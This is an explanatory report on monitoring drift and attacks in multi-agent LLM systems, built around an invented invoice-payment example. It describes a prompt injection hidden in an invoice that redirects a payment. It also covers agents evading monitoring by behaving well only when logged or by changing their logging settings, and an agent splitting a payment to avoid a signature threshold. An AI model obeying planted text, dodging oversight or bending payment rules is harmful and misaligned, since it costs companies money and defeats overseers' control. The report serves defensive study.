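# Measuring drift and adversarial risk in deployed multi-agent LLM systems

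## What a deployed multi-agent system is and how it can change or be attacked

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so it can act as well as answer. For example, it might look something up, read the result, call another tool, and continue until the task is finished. A multi-agent system is several agents that exchange messages or tasks, or share memory, to do one job. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) defines such a system formally as a set of agents a₁ to aₙ, where each agent aᵢ has a role rᵢ, a set of permitted tools Tᵢ and a trust boundary Bᵢ, which specifies the other agents that may send it messages.

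Companies already use agents for work that moves money. *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, from the analyst firm Forrester, reports that some enterprises run parts of accounts payable (the office that pays suppliers' bills) from end to end with little human intervention. *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome*, from the consultancy Deloitte, describes invoice-processing agents at a global consumer products company. Both firms sell advice in this market, so their accounts are better evidence that such systems exist than that they work well.

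### One invoice, four agents

The example throughout is an invented invoice system with four agents: a router, a document reader, a policy checker and a payments agent.

A packaging supplier emails a PDF bill for €4,180. The router identifies it as an invoice and sends the file's location to the document reader. The document reader calls a text-extraction tool and returns five fields: supplier, invoice number, amount, due date and bank account. The policy checker looks up the matching purchase order in a database, compares the amounts, and applies the company's rules, one of which requires a manager's signature above €10,000. This invoice is below that limit, so the policy checker approves it and passes the fields to the payments agent. The payments agent schedules the transfer through the bank's interface and adds a line to the ledger, without any employee having opened the PDF.

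All four agents can run on the same model, which the company rents from a provider over the internet. They differ in their harness, the software around the model: prompts, context management, tool connections and settings. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as the runtime layer around the model, and Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, compares the model to an engine that the harness helps put to use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. A good score for the document reader therefore may not hold if either one changes.

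Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* divides memory into two kinds by how long it lasts. Short-term memory is whatever is in the model's context window (the text the model can take into account at once) during a single run, here the contents of the PDF and the purchase order. Long-term memory, such as a note that this supplier always bills freight separately, is kept in external storage, and the harness puts it back into the context when it seems relevant.

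An invoice's trace is the linked record of all the model calls, tool calls and messages used to process it. A trace can differ from the facts. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the payments agent can report a transfer that the bank has no record of.

### Drift, and why "model drift" is a poor name for it

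Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's inputs, behaviour or results, measured against a baseline from an earlier period or test. A fall in the share of correctly paid invoices from 98% to 94% is performance drift. Behavioural drift is a change in how the agents act, whether or not the results get worse. For example, the document reader might start sending every invoice to the policy checker twice, while the payments are still correct.

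Practitioners often speak of "model drift" instead. *AI Assurance* (2026) uses the term for quiet changes that providers make to hosted models. In its example, a travel assistant recommends non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, but occasionally fails to do so after an update. The assistant throws no error, and the pattern continues for weeks before anyone identifies it. The term "model drift" suggests a change in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but the weights may not have changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after launch into three layers. Model-layer changes affect the weights. System-layer changes affect prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing and computing budgets. Surface-layer changes include differences between a provider's chatbot and its programming interface. Under the paper's definition, an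 undisclosed change to a classifier or routing rule is a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

For the invoice system the possible sources of drift look like this:

| What changes | Who usually changes it | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | A new model version behind the old name reads 04/05 as 5 April instead of 4 May |
| Prompt | Operator | Someone adds "keep messages short", and the document reader stops passing on early-payment discounts |
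| Settings | Operator | A lower reasoning setting saves time, and the policy checker overlooks clauses late in long contracts |
| Memory | The agents, as they work | A note from one exceptional case ("accept without purchase order") resurfaces in ordinary ones |
| Tools | Operator or software vendor | The order database begins to return amounts without tax, while invoices include it |
| Inputs | Suppliers | The largest supplier switches from PDFs to photographs of paper bills |
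| Serving software | Provider | A faulty server garbles characters in some outputs, among them digits of account numbers |

Several of these changes are well documented in real services. Abraham and Bucknall traced from DeepSeek's release notes that the Chinese developer kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Providers can also change prompts, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in its serving infrastructure that intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some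 requests went to the wrong servers and some outputs contained odd characters or broken code. In 2026, harness faults degraded Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Willison (2026) stresses in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models were not to blame.

Memory is the least settled entry in the table. Rath (2026) argues in *Agent Drift* that a multi-agent system can degrade without any update, because the agents' outputs return to them as inputs through shared memory and conversation history. This can reinforce a small bias, as when a router that slightly favours one specialist builds up a history of favouring it. The mechanism is plausible and would matter a great deal for a system that runs for months. But Rath's evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows, so it cannot establish how often or how fast this happens in deployed systems.

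Operators will find it difficult to rule out changes on the provider's side. Many providers offer dated, "pinned" model names that customers take to be fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested six OpenAI model names, four of them pinned, between March and May 2026. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests, with fixed settings, and recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI attaches to each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Over 11,600 requests per name, the pinned names returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name. This is evidence that the serving configuration shifted, but not that the answers got worse or even changed, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. Still, a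 pinned name guarantees less than it appears to. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the system it serves is the one its safety documents describe.

### How this differs from drift in classical machine learning

The word is older than language models. Suppose the company had, some years ago, trained a classifier to flag fraudulent invoices. Such a classifier is a function f that maps the features x of an invoice (amount, country, age of the supplier's account) to a label y, fraudulent or not. Training fixes f, and the operator leaves it alone until the next training run. What can move is the world, whose statistics factor into two parts:

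P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), the input distribution. It occurs, for example, when the company opens a branch in Poland and starts receiving many Polish invoices. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between an input and its correct answer. If fraudsters adopt the habits of honest suppliers, an invoice that would once have been harmless is now suspect. Even data drift is hard to detect after launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists this difficulty among the barriers to monitoring, along with a shortage of correct labels, which are often late, expensive or unavailable in live use.

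Both problems affect agents. The photographs of paper bills are data drift. If the company lowers the signature threshold from €10,000 to €5,000, that is concept drift, because the correct treatment of a €7,000 invoice changes and any test containing the old answer becomes wrong. Agents add a new problem, which is that f itself can change. Its output depends on the invoice and also on the weights, prompt, settings, memory, tools and serving software, and different parties can change each of these on different days. For this reason, *AI Assurance* rates a simultaneous change of model and prompt as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. An agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with everything held constant, so two differing runs are not enough to establish drift.

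### Adversarial risk and the planted line

So far nobody has meant any harm. Adversarial risk is the chance that an attack succeeds, combined with the harm if it does. Where the harm has a price, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and to add up the results over the different kinds of attack:

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p is the probability that an attack of a given kind succeeds and h is the loss when it does. An example with invented figures shows why both terms are necessary. A trick that makes the router misfile an invoice might work in half of all attempts and cost €20 of a clerk's time, an expected loss of €10 per attempt. A trick that redirects a payment might work once in 200 attempts and cost €40,000, an expected loss of €200 per attempt. Judged by success rate alone, the misfiled invoice would look a hundred times worse. Estimating a whole year's risk also requires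 the number of attempts, which attackers choose and laboratory tests cannot measure. Some harms, such as a leaked contract, cannot be priced, and for these it is more honest to report likelihood and harm separately.

The most important attack on the invoice system is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents at runtime, describes a nearly identical case. An attacker hides a line in a legitimate-looking invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white page, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that payment should go to a new account. The document reader's model receives the operator's instructions and the invoice's contents as one body of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. If it follows the planted line, it writes the attacker's account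 number into the bank-account field. The other agents then work as intended. The policy checker finds that the supplier and amount match the purchase order, and the payments agent pays the approved invoice.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) studies attacks on Google's protocol for payments by agents, using a system of four agents that includes a shopping agent and a payment processor. As in this report, the concern is transactions that are formally valid but contrary to what the user wanted. The paper makes the usual distinction between direct injection, where the user types the malicious instruction, and indirect injection, where the instruction arrives through outside content such as documents or messages from other agents. Messages between agents belong in the second category because the policy checker sees only the document reader's account of the PDF, so a compromised reader can mislead the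 next agent or pass the injection on to it.

Different defences act on different terms of the formula. Among the measures in *A2AS*, tags that mark the invoice as untrusted content aim to lower the probability that the model obeys the planted line. Restricting the agent to read-only access doesn't change that probability, but it removes the automatic payment. Requiring a person to confirm any new bank account can stop the transfer even after the model has obeyed the line, provided the person checks the details. *A2AS* acknowledges that employees cannot guarantee such checks for invoice details at scale.

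Agents can also overstep their task with no attacker involved. For example, the payments agent, instructed to clear the queue by Friday, might split a €12,000 invoice that awaits a signature into two €6,000 transfers that don't need one. In a milder, real case, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though by Anthropic's account it had found the customer a better solution. A company might not want an agent to use a similar loophole in its payment rules. The split payment and an attacker's payment can look much alike in a trace, so a reviewer has to search the inputs for text that asked for the act to tell them apart. The remedy also differs, since filtering invoices for planted text does not stop an agent that found the shortcut by itself. Rao and colleagues draw the boundary differently, placing deceptive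 behaviour by the AI system itself under security monitoring, alongside attacks from outside.

### Four questions

Rao and colleagues phrase their categories of monitoring as questions, and two of them cover most of the present subject: whether the system continues to work as intended, and whether it is secure against attacks and misuse. For measurement each is too broad, because it mixes things that require different evidence. Four narrower questions are easier to answer:

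1. Does the system still work? The evidence is outcomes compared with correct answers: did the right supplier receive the right sum?
2. Does it behave differently? The evidence is traces compared with a baseline: which tools did the agents call, in what order, and with how many messages?
3. Can an attacker succeed against it? The evidence is staged attacks, preferably on a copy that cannot move real money.
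4. Is someone attacking it now? The evidence is live traffic, where nobody has labelled the malicious invoices in advance.

The answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others. An invoice system can pay 99% of its test invoices correctly and still obey every instruction an attacker plants in an invoice, if the test invoices contain none. A new model version can halve the number of tool calls without changing the results. An agent whose behavior hasn't changed since last month will make mistakes after the signature threshold drops to €5,000. A week with no attacks in the security log may mean that none took place, or that one succeeded and the payments agent recorded it as an ordinary transfer.

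## What monitoring tools record and what they leave out

To answer any of these four questions, an operator needs a record of what the agents did, usually a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a vendor-neutral trace format and has been extending it to language models and agents since 2024.

### The trace of one invoice

A trace consists of spans. A span is the record of one timed operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. It contains an identifier, a start time, an end time and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. In the walk-through in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one question to a coding assistant produces a top-level span for the agent, with a child span for every model call and every tool call. The invoice system adds a level, because one workflow starts all four agents. Its trace for the €4,180 bill might look like this, with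 invented figures:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Workflow: pay invoice | 24.4 | |
| 2 | 1 | Agent: router | 2.1 | |
| 3 | 2 | Model call | 2.0 | 1,150 / 40 |
| 4 | 1 | Agent: document reader | 9.8 | |
| 5 | 4 | Model call | 1.9 | 900 / 60 |
| 6 | 4 | Tool: extract text | 3.7 | |
| 7 | 4 | Model call | 4.1 | 3,400 / 120 |
| 8 | 1 | Agent: policy checker | 7.2 | |
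| 9 | 8 | Model call | 2.0 | 1,300 / 70 |
| 10 | 8 | Tool: find purchase order | 0.4 | |
| 11 | 8 | Model call | 4.7 | 2,100 / 150 |
| 12 | 1 | Agent: payments agent | 5.1 | |
| 13 | 12 | Model call | 1.8 | 1,200 / 90 |
| 14 | 12 | Tool: schedule transfer | 1.1 | |
| 15 | 12 | Tool: add ledger line | 0.2 | |
| 16 | 12 | Model call | 1.9 | 1,400 / 50 |

Providers measure and bill text in tokens, which are word fragments. This invoice used 11,450 input tokens and 580 output tokens. The seven model calls took 18.4 of the 24.4 seconds, so if invoices take longer to process next month, an engineer can tell whether the model or the text extraction is responsible.

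Parent links show which operation started which, but not where information came from. The supplier's account number enters the system in span 6, the document reader copies it into its output in span 7, and it reaches the bank in span 14. No link connects these spans, because the reader and the payments agent are separate branches of the tree. Someone has to read the messages to follow the number from one agent to the next.

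Whether a monitoring tool records messages depends on its settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* grades each field by how strongly a tool should record it, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does the same for tool calls. Opt-in fields stay empty until the operator turns them on.

| Field | In the invoice trace | Level |
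|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | Model call, tool call, agent | Required |
| Error type | Timeout, server error | Required if the operation failed |
| Agent name and version | Document reader, 2.3 | Required if the application supplies them |
| Model requested | The name the harness asked for | Required if available |
| Model that answered | The name the provider returned | Recommended |
| Token counts, temperature | 3,400 in, 120 out | Recommended |
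| Tool name | Schedule transfer | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and results | Amount, account number, the bank's confirmation | Opt-in |
| Messages to and from the model | Text of the PDF, the five extracted fields | Opt-in |
| System instructions | The company's payment rules | Opt-in |

With the default settings, the trace of a successful attack can look almost the same as that of a normal run. Suppose the invoice contains the planted line about new bank details and the document reader follows it. The agents call the same tools in the same order, and the trace has the same sixteen spans as a normal run, with perhaps thirty extra input tokens. The planted line would appear in the result of span 6 and the attacker's account number in the arguments of span 14, but those fields are recorded only if the operator turns them on.

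The defaults also determine which kinds of drift an operator can trace to a cause. The trace shows a new temperature setting, but it shows a changed prompt only if someone also raised the agent's version number or had already turned on recording of system instructions. If the order database starts to return amounts without tax, the evidence is in the tool results, which the defaults don't record. The trace does include the model name the provider returns, but that name may stay the same when the model changes, as DeepSeek's did through ten releases.

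### Conventions that are still changing

Every field in these documents that is specific to generative AI has the status "Development", so its name or definition may still change. Only general fields, such as the error type and the server address, are stable. OpenTelemetry (2026) opened a separate repository for the generative-AI conventions in May, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers of the old documentation to it. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the definitions moved in June and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing and monitoring model traffic.

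Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows that one line of Python is enough to start tracing calls to OpenAI's models, though recording the text of prompts and answers requires a separate setting. Consistent traces are harder to collect because old and new field names are both in use. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools to keep sending the older fields by default and to offer the newer ones through a setting.

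In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranks thirteen libraries and frameworks by how closely they follow the conventions. He presents the ranking as personal, but the faults he describes are specific enough to check. Some libraries replace the standard field names with their own, and when field names don't match, the dashboard shows zeros and no error. One library sends every number as text, so the receiving system must convert token counts before adding them up.

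Faults like these can look like drift. Groves reports that OpenLIT attaches tool calls to the parent span as fields instead of giving each its own span. If the company switched to a library that does this, its count of tool spans per invoice would fall from four to zero, even though the agents were working as before. Groves also warns that a framework and an add-on library may both record the same operation, which would double the count. Operators who compute behavioural metrics from traces should therefore record the library version with the baseline and start a new baseline when the library changes. Groves advises inspecting raw spans and checking them against the conventions.

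### What a complete trace still lacks

Even if the operator switches on every field and every library works, the trace doesn't show whether the invoice went to the right supplier for the right sum. The errors recorded in a span are technical, such as a timeout or a rejected certificate. If the document reader takes 04/05 for 5 April instead of 4 May, all sixteen spans end without an error. The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation, but as Wang points out, the conventions only store the result. A rule, a human reviewer or an LLM judge has to produce it, and the score is only as good as that evaluator.

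A trace also cannot show which facts an agent's output depended on. Suppose the policy checker approved a bill while its context contained both a matching purchase order and the old note "accept without purchase order". The recorded messages show that both were present, but not whether the model would have approved the bill without the note. One way to find out is to rerun the call many times with and without the note and compare the approval rates. This requires the full recorded context and a provider that still serves the same model.

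Wang writes that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. Rao and colleagues cite work that found early promise in monitoring models' written reasoning and called for more research on how to do it.

Disagreement between agents is easier to miss because each agent's log can look normal. Suppose a supplier sends a corrected invoice that replaces one the company has already paid. The document reader notes "replaces invoice 097" in its output, but the harness passes on only the five agreed fields, none of which is for corrections. The policy checker finds the purchase order, confirms that the amount is below the limit, and approves the bill as a new purchase. The company pays twice, but alarms on error rates or latency do not go off because the reader's log shows a successful extraction and the checker's log shows a successful match. The disagreement appears when the outputs of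 spans 7 and 11 are compared. To catch it automatically, the operator needs both outputs, an identifier that ties them to the same invoice, and a rule that compares them.

### Traffic that crosses company boundaries

When agents run on different machines, the caller must send the trace's identifier with its request, or the receiver starts a new trace. Wang describes conventions for doing this with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Groves warns that one layer that doesn't comply breaks the trace. An engineer can repair that layer within a company, but when a trace crosses companies, both must agree to pass on the identifier, and even then each holds only its own spans.

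The invoice system's records stop at several points. At the bank, the trace ends with a confirmation. The model provider holds the records of its own servers, and those are the records that would show a faulty machine garbling account numbers. If the packaging supplier uses an agent to send bills and answer queries, each company records only its own side of the exchange. Some companies route their model traffic through a gateway, a server that logs everything passing through it, but Wang notes that a gateway misses local tools and any call that bypasses it.

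Rao and colleagues collected complaints about this split from both sides. One workshop participant could not see what outside applications did with the organisation's data. Model developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. The law can also prevent a company from sharing activity logs, which may contain personal data that it cannot share without consent, or data that it has promised business customers to keep private.

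### NIST AI 800-4

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, surveys such problems across AI systems in general. It draws on 87 papers from June 2025 or earlier and three online workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The report puts total attendance at over 250, but the three figures it lists (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the statements into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. NIST's own summary, *New Report*, describes the primary contribution as documenting challenges and reporting experts' views. The report is good evidence that practitioners find drift hard to detect, but Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, so operators cannot use it to choose a detector.

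The report's short passage on drift cites one paper on detecting shifts in the data, which is the classical kind of drift, and quotes two questions from participants. Changes in vendors' products come up elsewhere, under the pace of change. One of the two questions, about what happens to the measurement of drift when monitoring leads quickly to intervention, deserves more attention than it gets. If the operator edits the document reader's prompt every time accuracy dips, the accuracy curve stays level and no longer shows how much the system would have deteriorated without the edits. Participants also asked for baselines and for thresholds that trigger a review, but the report doesn't propose values for them.

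In discussing distributed logging, Rao and colleagues quote the observation that no observer can record the state of all agents in a large system at the same instant, because messages take time to arrive. In the invoice system, the policy checker might look up a supplier's bank details three seconds before a clerk corrects them, and the payments agent might look them up two seconds after the correction. Both lookups would succeed but return different accounts. Precise timestamps on the lookups and the correction would explain the difference, provided the machines' clocks agree.

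Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier the report lists specifically under security. An AI system may behave well when it detects monitoring and pursue other goals when the risk of detection is low. The report bases this concern on arguments in the literature and participants' questions, and cites no cases from deployed systems. Traces offer some protection because the harness, not the model, writes the spans. A transfer appears in the trace even if the payments agent leaves it out of its final message. But an agent that can run code might act through a program that nobody has instrumented, or change the logging settings. If only some invoices get full logging, an agent that can tell which ones could also misbehave only on the others.

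### Cost and privacy

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractically expensive for a bank. They give no storage figure, and the claim looks too strong for a system like the invoice example. At roughly four characters per token, the messages for one invoice take up about 50 kilobytes. Ten thousand invoices a day would produce about 180 gigabytes of text a year, which fits on a laptop.

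The claim is much more plausible for agents that work for hours. A harness usually sends the model the whole history again at each step, and the input field of every model call contains what was sent. If each step adds k tokens, the log after n steps contains

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 500 tokens per step, ten steps produce 27,500 logged tokens and 200 steps about ten million. Storing only what is new at each step would reduce the ten million to 100,000.

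Analyzing traces can cost more than storing them. An LLM judge that reads the full trace of every invoice processes about as many tokens as the agents did, so checking could cost nearly as much as the work. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its classifiers, which screen a model's outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. It did so by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged. Cases that the light check misses never reach the second analysis.

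Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend sampling and heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher. Sampling works well for slow changes that affect many invoices. At 10,000 invoices a day, a random 1% sample contains about a hundred, enough to track average latency or the number of tool calls. But it is likely to miss rare attacks. If ten invoices in a month contain a planted line, a 1% sample has only a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, chance of including at least one of them. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full trace of every invoice whose bank account differs from the one on file. The operator would have to decide which traces to keep at the end of each run, because the fields that OpenTelemetry recommends making available for sampling when a span begins, such as the operation, model and server address, contain no information about the account.

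The conventions also leave content out for privacy reasons. OpenTelemetry cites storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rights, and recommends that production systems with sensitive data or large volumes store the content externally and put only a reference in the span. The document lists a common format for that reference as work still to be done. Leaving out the content doesn't make a trace anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help outsiders identify the agent's user.

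Many suppliers in the invoice system are sole traders, so their names and bank details are personal data. Masking the account numbers protects the suppliers but also hides the field that a payment fraudster changes. The company could instead store a keyed hash, a code computed from the account number with a secret key. If the account number changes, so does the hash, and an employee without the key cannot work out the number from it.

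### The monitoring duty in the EU

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a system for monitoring them after launch, in proportion to the technology and its risks. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from the organisations that use the AI system or from other sources. Providers must also write a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, a requirement that closely fits multi-agent systems. But the article sets no metric, drift threshold or trace format, and it does not oblige another company whose agents exchange messages with the AI system to hand over its logs.

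The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or assessing creditworthiness. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems and refers to the postponed requirements, so it takes practical effect on the same dates.

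The Act does not list paying suppliers' bills as a high-risk use, so the duty probably would not apply to the invoice system. From December 2027, the duty would apply to a bank whose agents score individual loan applicants. If the bank had built the system itself, it would have the provider's obligations.

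## Measuring whether the system still does its tasks

The invoice system succeeds when it pays a bill correctly, once and on time. An operator can estimate how often this happens from a fixed test set, a graded sample of live invoices, or indirect signs such as corrections and complaints.

### Three sources of a success rate

A fixed test set is a set of tasks with known answers that the operator reruns unchanged on the deployed system. The company might keep 300 old invoices, have the agents pay them through a dummy bank, and compare the ledger with the correct one. Because the tasks stay the same, a lower score is due to either a change in the system or chance. But the test becomes outdated as the company's work changes. The old PDFs include no photographs of paper bills, and a new signature threshold makes some of the stored answers wrong. The test copy may also differ from the live system,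 for example by starting with an empty memory or running another build of the harness.

A clerk can check a sample of live invoices by comparing each payment with the PDF, but at five minutes apiece, 200 invoices take almost 17 hours. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, is much cheaper but also makes mistakes. The success rate on live invoices also depends on both how well the agents work and what suppliers send that week. If a large supplier starts to send blurred photographs, the rate falls even though the agents work as well as before.

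Indirect signs of errors, such as payments that clerks override, tasks that the agents retry, and complaints from suppliers, need no grader. But overrides and complaints depend on somebody noticing an error and reacting to it. As clerks come to trust the system, they check less, so overrides can fall while errors rise. A supplier who receives the same payment twice may keep quiet. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects incidents from a production agent system. In these incidents, no task visibly failed and no detector raised an alert, and people discovered them hours to months later.

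Retries are easier to interpret together with their cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines cost per success as the cost of all attempts, including failures, recovery and human review, divided by the number of successes. If the document reader starts needing three attempts instead of one, the success rate can stay at 90% while the cost per success rises.

### Average success and reliability

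Two different systems can have the same average success rate of 90%. In one, every invoice has a 90% chance of correct payment each time the agents process it. In the other, the agents always pay nine kinds of invoice correctly and always fail on the tenth. The operator has to run each test task several times to tell the two systems apart.

The usual measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers. It is called pass^k and is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one good answer, but a company can't send five payments and keep the correct one. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

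pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, pass^k is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@k is 27/28, or 96%.

For k = 5, pass^k is 59% (0.9⁵) for the system with a 90% chance of success on every invoice, and 90% for the system that always fails on one kind of invoice in ten. A model update could turn the second system into the first without changing the average success rate. A supplier that bills monthly would notice, because the chance that all twelve of its payments in a year are correct would be 28%.

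The operator has to measure pass^k directly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that it equals the average success rate to the power k only if runs are independent, which they often are not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that estimates of pass^k assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. In the invoice system, someone has to reset the order database between runs, or the second attempt will find a purchase order that the first already used.

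According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average score, too often from a single run. Even a handful of runs can leave the success rate uncertain. A task with no successes in N runs may still have a success probability above zero, according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026). Perfect scores call for the same caution, since an agent with a true success rate of 55% on a task will pass five runs out of five about 5% of the time.

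### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the operator grades 200 independent tasks a week and the true success rate is 90%. The standard error, which measures how far a weekly reading typically lies from the true rate, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of weekly readings will fall between 86% and 94% even if nothing changes.

Now the true rate falls to 87%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 0.84 and 1.96, so each period needs

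n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

tasks. At 200 a week, that is almost nine weeks before the change and nine weeks after it. A comparison of one week with the next has only about a 16% chance of detecting the fall. Large drops are much easier, and for a fall from 90% to 80% about 200 tasks on each side are enough. All of this concerns a single planned comparison. Repeating it every week produces more false alarms, which is why continuous monitoring needs alarm rules of its own.

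Real invoices are rarely independent. If the 200 come from 20 suppliers with ten invoices each, one template that the document reader misreads can cause ten errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same supplier, the 200 invoices provide as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, independent ones.

A paired test gets more out of each task. The operator runs the same invoices through the old and the new version and looks at those whose result changed. Suppose 5% go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The net fall is again three points, but the required number of invoices is now

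n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 600

because the 93% with unchanged results add almost no noise. The saving depends on how much the two versions agree. If their results on the same invoice were no more alike than results on different invoices, about 20% would change and the paired test would also need 1,770.

Chance differences between runs reduce the agreement, so it helps to run each task several times per version. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the successes per task in each setting and applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the tasks by the size of their change and checks whether gains or losses dominate. The operator can pair results from a fixed test set or from replays of recorded live invoices, but can't pair this week's live success rate with last week's, because the invoices are different.

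### When the judge changes

So far the grades have been correct. Suppose instead that an LLM judge accepts 95% of correct payments and also, wrongly, 30% of incorrect ones. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

0.95p + 0.30(1 − p)

or 88.5% when p is 90% and 86.6% when p is 87%. The three-point fall has shrunk to two, and detecting it takes about 4,500 tasks in each period. If the judge also becomes more lenient that month and accepts 50% of incorrect payments, the measured rate rises to about 89% while the true rate falls.

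A new version of the judge's model can change the scores it gives. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models graded the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a special set of test cases, but on ordinary proposals the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so someone reading only the justifications would have seen nothing wrong.

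The remedy depends on what has changed. If all scores shift but the order of the items stays the same, Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating them. If the order changes, no conversion can restore it, so the operator has to grade the items again. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score should not be used. To find out which case applies, Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls to the new judge on items of known quality before switching to it. Those items should come from the operator's own work, since the Mistral version that failed on research proposals could still tell good from bad in code review.

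A judge can also become less accurate while its model and prompt stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people when the cases or the rules change. For example, a judge prompt written for PDFs may work badly on photographs.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the system has got worse or the judge has changed. The operator keeps an anchor set, which is a fixed set of human-graded items, and has the current judge regrade some of them at regular intervals. The agents can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones changes, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, the method detected a switch of the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When the judge's prompt was made stricter, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. If the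 alarms for the system and the judge go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge by design, so it can miss a fault in the agents that begins when the judge changes.

Li's anchors stay the same while the live cases change, so they cannot reveal the drift that *PromptOps* describes. To detect that drift, the operator needs fresh human grades. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people grade about 300 newly generated texts every week. The team measures how often the judge agrees with the majority of the raters and compares this with how often each individual rater does. This is a fair standard because the raters also disagree with each other.

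Human graders also miss failures. For *MASIF* (2026), two people checked 45 multi-agent traces that an LLM judge had already searched for failures. Together they found 21 more, but only five were found by both.

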